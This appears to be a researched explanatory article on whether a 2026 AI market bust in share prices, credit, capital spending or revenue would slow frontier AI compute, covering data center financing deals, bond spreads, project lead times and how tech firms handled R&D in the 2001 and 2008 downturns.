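# Would an AI Market Bust Slow Frontier AI and Change Its Risks?

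## What an AI market bust is and how money turns into AI capability

An AI market bust is a large, lasting fall in the value of AI companies, in the credit available to them, or in spending on the chips and data centers they depend on. It matters to AI safety because the most advanced systems cost so much. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for compute, the computing power used to train, test and run their models. Some of their money comes from customers and some from investors and lenders, who can stop funding them.

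An AI market bust might slow progress and give governments and researchers more time to deal with the dangers. Or progress might continue almost unchanged, with fewer firms in the race and less money for safety work. Much depends on whether share prices, lending or infrastructure spending has fallen. In the second half of 2026, chip shares and AI lending both dropped steeply, while the largest technology companies spent more on AI infrastructure than ever before.

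### Four events that people call a bust

News reports use "bust" to mean falling share prices, tighter credit, cuts in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centers) or falling AI revenue. These hurt different parties, and in 2026 they did not move together.

When a company's share price falls, it keeps the cash it has but raises less by selling new shares, and its employees' stock loses value. The fall therefore hurts most where a company still needs outside money. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, a common gauge of chip companies' shares, reached its record on June 22, 2026. In early July it lost 12% in two sessions while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a broader index, hit a record. Constantin (2026), in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, described investors moving out of chips and into software. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than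 10% for a Second Straight Month*, recorded losses of 15% in October and almost 12% in November, the first consecutive monthly losses of more than 10% since 2008. By the end of November the index was 35.5% below its June peak but still 33% above where it had begun the year. That month, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, lost a quarter of its value, while Broadcom, another chipmaker, lost less than 1%.

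Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, estimated that the wider group of companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November. AI shares rallied in the last days of November.

When credit tightens, lenders charge more or refuse to lend. This first affects neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent them out. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reports Financial Times figures showing that worldwide issuance of AI-related debt dropped from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The head of JPMorgan confirmed that the bank was tightening credit, and Firmus, an AI cloud provider backed by Nvidia, shelved a stock market listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Two monthly figures are thin evidence of a trend, because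 a few very large bond sales can greatly change a month's total. Lending did not stop in September, since Schmedders attributes a later fall in AI bond prices to the high volume of new bonds.

A cut in capital expenditure would reduce future compute most directly, but so far it has not happened. The most important firms here are the hyperscalers, very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, a record and 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. In October, the four companies planned to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft did trim its plan by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Early guidance points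 to higher spending again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

The hyperscalers could do this in a credit squeeze because they pay for most of their building out of their own earnings. But their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. According to Mills, debt now funds a third of AI capital expenditure. Record spending in the third quarter therefore shows that building can continue through a few months of scarce credit, but it is weak evidence that building could continue through a few years of it.

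AI revenue was the healthiest of the four. In late October Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value, about $500 billion, in the worst trading day of its history. Investors were focused on slower growth in search and the cost of data centers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that the results that set off the fall also showed revenue at Google's cloud division more than doubling. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for a stock market listing, called that disappointing by Anthropic's standards. It was still more than the company's revenue for the whole first half of the year, which was $16.3 billion according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).

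Falling revenue would harm AI developers differently from falling share prices, because developers sign contracts for compute years ahead and their customers don't commit for that long. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers even if its own customers leave, which they can do at any time. A developer with plenty of cash can keep operating after its share price falls, but one that loses its customers has to find other money to pay for compute.

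The four did not occur together in 2026, but they still could. Schmedders describes how one could set off another without anybody defaulting. Many AI shares, bonds and private loans depend on the same handful of technology giants. If one of those giants announced lower spending plans, investors would mark down several holdings at once, and lenders might then refuse to fund new projects unrelated to that company.

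### From investment to compute

Money becomes capability through several steps, each with its own delay. A hyperscaler or neocloud buys chips and puts them in a data center. A developer rents the chips, or uses them directly if it is part of the company that owns them. The developer then divides the computing power between research and paying users.

Because chips differ in capacity, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. On this kind of measure, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024,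 doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

A cut in capital expenditure would have to be very deep before total compute shrank, because a company that stops buying chips keeps the ones it has. Google expects its servers to last six years. If quarterly chip sales had always grown 2.5-fold per year, all the chips ever sold would equal about five quarters of sales at the present level. If buyers then held their purchases at that level, the world's stock of chips would still grow by about 80% over the following year, compared with 150% if sales kept growing at the same rate. If they halved their purchases, the stock would grow by about 40%. These are rough estimates because they ignore chips that wear out, and sales before 2024 did not follow the same curve.

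Total compute also does not translate directly into frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest served other companies and purposes. A developer with money could therefore keep expanding even if the world built fewer data centers, by outbidding others for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so they could lose it if they could no longer pay, even while the world total kept rising.

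Their compute spending has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

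### What a training run costs, and where the rest goes

Developers use compute mainly in three ways. First, they run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release. Second, they do the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. Third, they use it for inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. R&D compute covers the first two uses but not serving customers.

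No developer whose spending anyone has broken down puts most of its money into one giant training run, contrary to popular belief. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the R&D compute bills that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the size of its published models and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

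| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The sample is only three companies, and the estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially hard to estimate. The shares are also of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of computation is probably higher.

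The same paper gives the formula for turning a run's size into its cost:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2.25 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips as fast as the H100, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. Across the two ranges, the cost varies from $120 million to $560 million. A bust that left chips idle would lower the hourly price, the last term of the formula, and make the same run cheaper.

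No developer publishes what its latest model cost to train, so frontier estimates have to start from company totals. OpenAI's final training runs for the models it released around 2024, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million altogether. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of R&D compute as those in the table, they cost between $400 million and $900 million that year. Applying both ratios to Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 gives roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year for all its final runs, and less for any single model. This extrapolation is loose because the 60 to 40 split may well have shifted toward inference as revenue grew, and the quarterly bill includes some infrastructure that is not compute.

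Even so, the rough proportions matter for what a bust would do. A developer that had to cut its compute budget by a third could still complete the final training run of its next model if it chose to cut experiments or free users' access instead. Because developers use experiments to find out which methods work, cutting them would hurt the models after the next one. If revenue fell because customers left, the chips that had served them would become available, and a developer already committed to paying for those chips could use them for research until its cash ran out.

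The last link, from compute to capability, is the least certain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data center investment as a bet by developers that computing power will remain important. It says progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research.

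### A bust as cause and a bust as evidence

A bust can change the course of AI by reducing the compute available. It can also be evidence of something that was already true about AI. People who ask whether a crash would delay advanced AI often confuse the two.

AI stocks can fall for reasons unrelated to what models can do, as they did in early November 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of 10% from its peak, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also cites higher interest rates, which had already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money. This might still slow AI down. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated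 that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the data center capacity expected in the United States in 2028 at risk. The harm would come entirely from having less compute, and most of it would go away if the limits ended and borrowing became cheap again.

Now suppose developers trained a new generation of models with several times the compute of the last and got little improvement because they had run short of useful data. Bengio and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck. Customers would put off buying, shares would fall, and hyperscalers would cut back their plans. Compute would grow more slowly in this case too, but the more important effect would be that each unit of compute produced less progress, which cheaper financing would not fix.

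Even disappointing news about a company's models is easy to misread as a sign of slower AI progress. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use, and notes that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% on the revenue figure. This was bad news for Anthropic, but its models compared poorly partly because OpenAI's new model was impressive, which if anything suggests faster progress across the field. Alphabet's record fall in October is partly similar, since one of the fears behind it was that AI would take business from Google's search engine.

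How much a bust should change a forecaster's estimate that AI progress is stalling depends on how much more likely the bust would be if progress were stalling than if it were not. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress is stalling, and that a crash of a certain size has a 60% chance of happening if it is and a 30% chance if it is not. After seeing the crash and knowing nothing else, the forecaster should raise the 20% estimate to 33%. If the forecaster then learns that an election set off the crash, and would have done so either way, the estimate should return to 20% and the forecaster should consider only the lost compute.

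Forecasts that ignore what caused a crash can overestimate or underestimate the slowdown that follows. Someone who treats every crash as evidence of weak technology will expect a long slowdown even when rising interest rates caused the crash. By the same logic, they should have expected faster progress in the spring, when chip shares were climbing toward their June record, and should still expect it based on the figures for 2026 as a whole. Someone who counts only the lost compute will expect a quick recovery once investors return, even when a real technical disappointment caused the crash. Where weak technology caused a past crash, some of the slowdown that followed would have happened anyway, so attributing all of it to the crash overstates the effect of busts.

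Most actual busts have mixed causes, and the autumn of 2026 was no exception. The fear about debt reflected a fear about returns. The research firm Gartner, in figures that Mills cites, expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Weak models, slow adoption by customers, or cheaper models could each produce such a gap. One AI company founder whom Mills quotes thinks businesses may need a decade or two to reorganize around AI, and some companies are already cutting their bills by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only weak models would be a reason to expect less capable AI, but the revenue gap looks the same under all three explanations.

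## How falling share and bond prices reach data center building

Falling share and bond prices hurt a company when it next needs outside money. If its shares have lost a third of their value, it must issue 50% more of them to raise the same sum. If its bonds have fallen, new lenders will want a return similar to what the old bonds now offer. A bond that pays $6 a year and sells for $77 instead of $100 returns 7.8% a year, not counting the gain when it is repaid at $100, so few investors would lend to the same company at 6%.

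Even the richest technology companies now sell shares and bonds often enough for falling prices to matter. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, note that Alphabet announced an $85 billion sale of new equity and that Meta followed in late October with plans for $95 billion. But a growing part of the money for chips and data centers is lent to separate companies that exist only to own them. Whether falling prices stop construction depends largely on the contracts behind those loans.

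### One deployment, from lender to chip

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue at the time was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how outside funding paid for most of the investment.

The chips are TPUs, AI processors that Google develops with Broadcom. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing platform with Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment managers, to supply AI developers with more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). The platform's first transaction was Anthropic's lease of just over one gigawatt. Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, and together with Blackstone and several global banks they committed $34.5 billion.

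The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction, rather than Anthropic. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. The lenders are due to release around $24 billion by summer 2027. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the amount lent never greatly exceeds what the delivered racks can secure.

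If Anthropic repaid the full amount in five equal yearly payments at an average interest rate of 6%, it would owe about $8.2 billion a year, though this is only a rough guide to the real schedule. The company expects to pay more than $125.2 billion in total to lease Broadcom's chips, according to its prospectus as described in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* (董, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg.

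The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different claims on the money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

A backstop is a promise by a stronger party to cover part of a lender's loss. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds would go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom would pay them whatever they were still owed. Broadcom reports a maximum exposure of $29 billion in its quarterly filing. The exposure grows as racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

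If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for half of that, the A1 and A2 lenders would take all $17.25 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12.75 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks instead sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion.

The buildings have separate financing. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents space for Anthropic at five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, and the companies that own the sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. Google promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The buildings carry about $11 million of debt per megawatt and the chips up to $34 million, so roughly 70% of the borrowed money depends on equipment that loses value much faster than a building.

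### What a backstop is worth

The A2 lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while the B lenders demanded 8.5%. On the $24 billion of A2 debt, that 2.75-percentage-point difference comes to $660 million a year.

Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because A2 lenders have the backstop and are also repaid before B lenders. A senior loan with no backstop would still have had first claim on the racks, so lenders would probably have charged less than 8.5% for it. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to A2 lenders.

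The bound applies only to the interest rate, not to the amount investors would provide. They provided $4.5 billion, relying on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips. The deal doesn't show that they would have provided another $30 billion on those terms at 8.5% or any other rate. When lenders are nervous, a backstop may matter more for getting a loan at all than for making it cheaper.

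### Where the contracts can break

CoreWeave, the neocloud, shows what happens when a company has to borrow again after lenders start to want higher interest. Rike and Buchanan report that 96% of its debt carries interest of about 7%, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which would fund its next data centers, now want 15% to 16%. At 15%, CoreWeave would pay $150 million a year in interest on each $1 billion it borrowed, up from $70 million at 7%.

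The effect of that extra $80 million depends on how long the borrower has to repay. Chips need to pay for themselves within about five years. Repaying $1 billion in five equal yearly payments costs $244 million a year at 7% and $298 million at 15%, an increase of 22%. Over twenty years, which suits a building better, the yearly payment rises from $94 million to $160 million, or 69%. Expensive credit therefore raises payments by a much larger percentage for buildings than for the chips inside them.

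Some borrowers will have to return to lenders. 董, in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！*, describes chip financings that pair short bank loans with leases of 15 to 19 years. The loans come due between 2028 and 2032, and the plan works only if borrowers can refinance them on terms close to today's. A credit squeeze in 2026 that ended by 2028 might do these projects little harm, but even a milder one in 2029 could cause them to fail.

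A loan can also outlast the contract that pays for it. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to Schmedders. For the last two years of such a loan, CoreWeave must find new customers at the market price of computing power at that time. Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of the company's revenue in 2025. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, but a bust deep enough to empty CoreWeave's data centers would also hurt Nvidia. In mid-October, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied odds of more than 60% within five years. Such prices usually overstate the true odds because sellers charge extra for bearing the risk.

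Construction delays cause trouble before any rent comes in. Oracle, a software and cloud company that has borrowed heavily to expand, agreed to lease a New Mexico data center called Project Jupiter, which helped the developers borrow $18 billion from about 20 banks. In the summer of 2026, the state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans. In September, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reported that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes events outside a company's control. The notice reserved Oracle's right to delay lease payments without canceling the lease. Oracle says the project is on schedule.

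The right to wait protects Oracle's cash, which helps investors who hold its bonds, but it delays the income that the project's banks were counting on. Bonds for other data centers with Oracle as tenant fell that morning and recovered only partly by evening. By mid-October, about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle campus, apparently the same ones, had fallen into what Mills calls stressed territory.

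A backstop on the rent doesn't necessarily cover a delay. At Lake Mariner, the site of one of Anthropic's five data centers, Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease begins. Until then, lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, which has promised to fund completion. The debt pays 7.75%, and Epoch AI thinks the risk of delay is one reason for the high rate.

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has a different weakness, because Meta, the tenant, can leave. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. A vehicle called Beignet raised about $27 billion of debt, around 90% of the project's value. Schmedders cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that the project has $1.12 available for every $1 due on the debt, so a fall of about 11% in that cash would leave no margin. Meta's leases can run to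 2049, but Meta can end them every four years. If it does, the site goes up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall below an agreed minimum price.

Hyperion's lenders are therefore relying more on Meta's credit than on the building. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for the vehicle that had borrowed about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. These changes did not depend on problems at either site. If Meta left Hyperion, the data center would still exist, but lenders would probably charge more to finance the next one with a similar exit clause.

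### Which borrowers lost investors' trust

Bond prices also fall when government interest rates rise for reasons unrelated to AI. To separate these falls from AI-related ones, analysts look at the spread, the extra yield a bond pays over a safe benchmark. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Reuters compared spreads on 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the median increases over the three months to early December.

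| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Extra yearly interest on $1 billion of new debt |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 178 basis points | $17.8 million |
| Data center projects | 118 basis points | $11.8 million |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points | $3.0 million |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points | $1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the interest rate on a new loan would rise by as much as the yield on existing bonds has. By this measure, borrowing costs have barely risen for the four companies that spend the most. Even for data center projects, the increase alone would not stop much building. Adding 118 basis points to a 7% interest rate raises the yearly payment on a twenty-year loan by about 9%. But the sample includes only borrowers that had sold bonds, not projects that investors turned away, so the figures probably understate how hard it has become for weak borrowers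 to raise money.

### Was financing the limit after all?

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic, whose revenue was a fraction of that, and much of the money was arranged in early 2026, before its revenue surged. This was good evidence that lenders would bet on a young company's growth, but credit was plentiful at the time.

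Within weeks credit was scarce, and AI debt issuance in September was about a fifth of June's. By September 22, buyers of highly rated bonds were wary of AI companies but were bidding eagerly for the debt of banks and industrial firms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

On October 26 Anthropic got its chips financed anyway, in a deal almost twice the size of the first. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new financing vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. About $43.5 billion of the financing is senior debt, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, and Broadcom supports an equivalent amount. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must cover any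 gap between 72.5% of the outstanding lease and what the racks sell for. For example, if $40 billion were left on the lease and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion.

The deal nearly failed. 董 reports that some of the banks considered leaving in the final weeks because they felt the pay was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, negotiated with them over the last weekend and agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. Epoch AI had expected that later deals could become larger and cheaper if the early ones performed well. This deal was larger, but the banks had to be paid more to stay in it.

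It may also have been smaller than Broadcom first wanted. In August SiliconANGLE relayed a report that the company was seeking $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and perhaps $30 billion of junior debt. But *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) says those talks also covered other customers, and by October Broadcom was separately arranging more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips, so it may have split one plan into two.

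Smaller borrowers fared much worse. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the $63 billion deal, was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center run by Lambda, a neocloud, even after roughly doubling the yield. So Epoch AI's conclusion has held for a leading developer backed by a strong supplier, but does not extend to the neoclouds that build much of the remaining capacity.

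Even the leading developers are constrained by the number of strong suppliers. Broadcom's two backstops for Anthropic could total about $70 billion if both peaked together, more than the $66.7 billion Broadcom itself owed in May. They probably won't peak together, since the first will be shrinking while the second grows. But about 45% of Broadcom's revenue comes from five end customers, so a bust that made Anthropic default would probably cut Broadcom's income too. The rating agency Moody's has warned that the risk rises if Broadcom does several such deals in quick succession.

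The banks also don't yet know whether other investors want the debt. They plan to sell about $21 billion of it as bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. If buyers stay away, the banks will have to keep the loans or sell them at a loss, and will be able to lend less afterward. Anthropic should still get these chips because the financing is committed. A failed bond sale would therefore mainly hurt whoever needs the next loan.

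### How long a cut takes to reach computing power

A funding squeeze affects computing power only after a delay, because lenders commit money in advance and construction is slow. Epoch AI has estimated lead times, the time between deciding on a project and having it in use. The last column below uses these estimates to show when a decision in December 2026 not to start a project would take effect.

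| Canceled project | Usual lead time | When the missing capacity would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for an existing building | About half a year | Mid-2027 |
| Data center | 1 to 2 years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Late 2028 |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Late 2030 to late 2031 |

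Some projects fall far outside these typical figures. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Epoch AI expects Hyperion to take four or five years. Stopping a half-finished project would have an effect sooner than never starting one. But lenders who have paid for half a data center have a strong reason to pay for the rest, because an unfinished building is poor security for a loan.

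Computing power would therefore fall fastest if companies stopped ordering chips for buildings that are ready for them. A neocloud that can't borrow has to do this almost immediately. The effect would be weaker across the whole market, because suppliers have made commitments too. In May, Broadcom had binding orders to buy $128 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, nearly all of it in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. If some customers dropped out, Broadcom would have a strong incentive to offer the chips to others at a lower price.

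A pause in chip orders is also fairly easy to undo. Once money returns, a company with an empty, powered building can fill it with chips in about six months, while a company that stopped building has to wait another year or two for somewhere to put them. A credit squeeze that lasted only through the winter of 2026 could therefore leave a shortage of data centers in 2028. Spreads have also widened most for data center projects, apart from Oracle, and a higher interest rate adds the most to their yearly cost.

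## What large technology firms did with research spending in 2001, 2008 and 2022

A shortage of money slows AI only if companies cut the research and computing power behind new models, rather than marketing, offices or dividends. In the downturns of 2001, 2008 and 2022, most large technology firms maintained or raised their research and development (R&D) spending. They cut capital expenditure more than R&D. The firms that made big R&D cuts were those whose customers had almost stopped buying.

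The figures below come from company annual reports. Each table compares the year before a downturn with the second year after it. Fiscal years end in June at Microsoft, in July at Cisco, and in September at Apple and Lucent.

### 2001: the internet and telecom bust

In the late 1990s, phone companies borrowed heavily to build networks for internet traffic. When investors stopped funding them, they stopped ordering equipment from suppliers such as Lucent and Nortel. Lucent blamed a weak economy, too much network capacity, bankrupt customers and scarce capital in its *Annual Report 2002* (2002), and reported that American operators of wired networks had cut their capital spending by about 40%.

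| Firm | R&D, 2000 → 2003 | R&D share of revenue | Capital expenditure | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.8bn → $4.7bn | 16.4% → 14.5% | $0.9bn → $0.9bn | +40% |
| Intel | $3.9bn → $4.4bn | 11.6% → 14.5% | $6.7bn → $3.7bn | −11% |
| IBM | $5.2bn → $5.1bn | 5.8% → 5.7% | $5.6bn → $4.4bn | +1% |
| Cisco | $2.7bn → $3.1bn | 14.3% → 16.6% | $1.1bn → $0.7bn | 0% |
| Lucent | $3.2bn → $1.5bn | 11.0% → 17.6% | $1.9bn → $0.3bn | −71% |
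| Nortel | $3.6bn → $2.0bn | 13.0% → 19.2% | $1.9bn → $0.2bn | −64% |

The IBM and Nortel figures are not directly comparable across years. IBM sold its disk drive business and bought a large consulting firm in 2002, so its 2003 figures cover a different mix of businesses. Nortel's 2000 figures are as first reported, but its 2003 figures come from a later filing that corrected earlier accounts.

Microsoft had little reason to cut research spending because its sales kept growing. Its *Income Statements* show R&D falling 2% in fiscal 2002, but much of its engineers' pay was in stock options, which companies could then leave out of their reported expenses. With options included, R&D rose 3%, according to a note in Microsoft's *Accounting Policies*. Microsoft also held $38.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2002, about nine times its yearly R&D budget.

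Intel is a better test because its sales fell by 21% in 2001. It cut R&D by only 3% that year, and by 2002 was spending more than it had before the cut. It also raised capital expenditure to $7.3 billion in 2001 to equip factories for its next generation of chips, then halved it over the following two years. Intel was still profitable, so it could pay for this without borrowing.

Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, had plenty of cash but still cut research once its managers expected lower sales. The table doesn't show this cut because Cisco was still growing fast in 2000. Its R&D spending peaked at $3.9 billion in fiscal 2001 and was 20% lower two years later. Its sales fell by 15% in fiscal 2002, from $22.3 billion to $18.9 billion, and then stayed there, according to Cisco's *2004 Annual Report to Shareholders* (2004). A results announcement, Cisco's *Q1 Revenues*,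 put its cash and investments at $21.2 billion in October 2002, enough to cover its R&D for more than six years. Cisco cut sales and marketing more than research. In the first nine months of fiscal 2002, its sales and marketing spending was 22% lower than a year earlier, while its R&D was 12% lower.

Lucent and Nortel lost most of their revenue and cut R&D spending by about half, so R&D took up a larger share of revenue at both companies. In fiscal 2001, Lucent's revenue fell by 26%, but its R&D spending still rose by 11% because it had just acquired several companies and was developing new optical and wireless products. Lucent then cut R&D spending by 34% in fiscal 2002 and by 36% in fiscal 2003.

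Nokia also sold network equipment but made most of its money from mobile phones. Its sales were flat between 2000 and 2002, and it raised R&D spending by 18%, from €2.6 billion to €3.1 billion. Being a telecom supplier in 2001 therefore did not by itself force a company to cut research. The damage was worst for suppliers that depended on a few phone companies building new networks.

### How debt made the cuts deeper

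Falling sales explain most of the difference between these companies, but debt also mattered. Nortel's bank agreements required it to maintain minimum levels of earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). The minimum for the first quarter of 2002 was a loss of $500 million, according to Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2001. Nortel planned to spend about $625 million on R&D that quarter. Every dollar of researchers' pay lowered EBITDA by a dollar, but the calculation excluded certain restructuring charges. A company close to breaching such a limit can therefore raise its EBITDA by laying off researchers, even if severance payments temporarily reduce its cash.

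At $625 million a quarter, Nortel would have spent $2.5 billion on R&D in 2002. It actually spent $2.1 billion, a third less than in 2001, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2003. Nortel attributed the drop to layoffs and lower business volume, so the bank limits were probably a secondary cause. It cut capital expenditure much faster, from $1.3 billion in 2001 to $352 million in 2002 and $172 million in 2003.

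Lucent's customers' debts were a bigger problem than its own. It had lent phone companies money to buy its equipment, and many of them could not repay the loans. In fiscal 2001 Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad loans and unpaid bills, nearly two-thirds of what it spent on R&D that year. Broadcom faces a similar danger from its backstops for Anthropic's chip leases.

Lucent was not about to run out of cash when it made its largest cuts. It had sold several businesses, and its cash and short-term investments had tripled in two years to $4.4 billion in September 2002. But it expected revenue to fall another 20% the following year, and revenue actually fell 31%. Managers in this position cut research because they don't know how long their cash has to last.

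### What Lucent stopped researching

In fiscal 2002, Lucent cut research roughly in line with the fall in sales to each group of customers. It told investors that about 75% of its R&D cuts fell on the division that served wired networks, whose share of the research budget dropped from 60% to 53%. Applied to Lucent's total R&D spending, these shares imply that the division's R&D fell from about $2.1 billion to $1.2 billion, or 42%, while its revenue fell by 48%. R&D in the rest of the company fell by about 23%, and revenue in the wireless division fell by 13%.

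Lucent also dropped work that was nearly finished. In June 2000 it bought Chromatis, a start-up developing optical equipment for city networks, and expected to complete the research for another $7.8 million. It abandoned the product line during the next fiscal year and wrote off what remained of the purchase price. Lucent could easily have paid to finish the product, but by then few phone companies were buying such equipment. An AI developer that lost its paying customers might likewise shelve a model it could afford to finish, if running the model for users would lose money.

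### 2008: the financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis did less harm to the largest technology companies. Their sales barely fell, and most had little need to borrow.

| Firm | R&D, 2007 → 2010 | R&D share of revenue | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $7.1bn → $8.7bn | 13.9% → 13.9% | $2.3bn → $2.0bn |
| Intel | $5.8bn → $6.6bn | 15.0% → 15.1% | $5.0bn → $5.2bn |
| Google | $2.1bn → $3.8bn | 12.8% → 12.8% | $2.4bn → $4.0bn |
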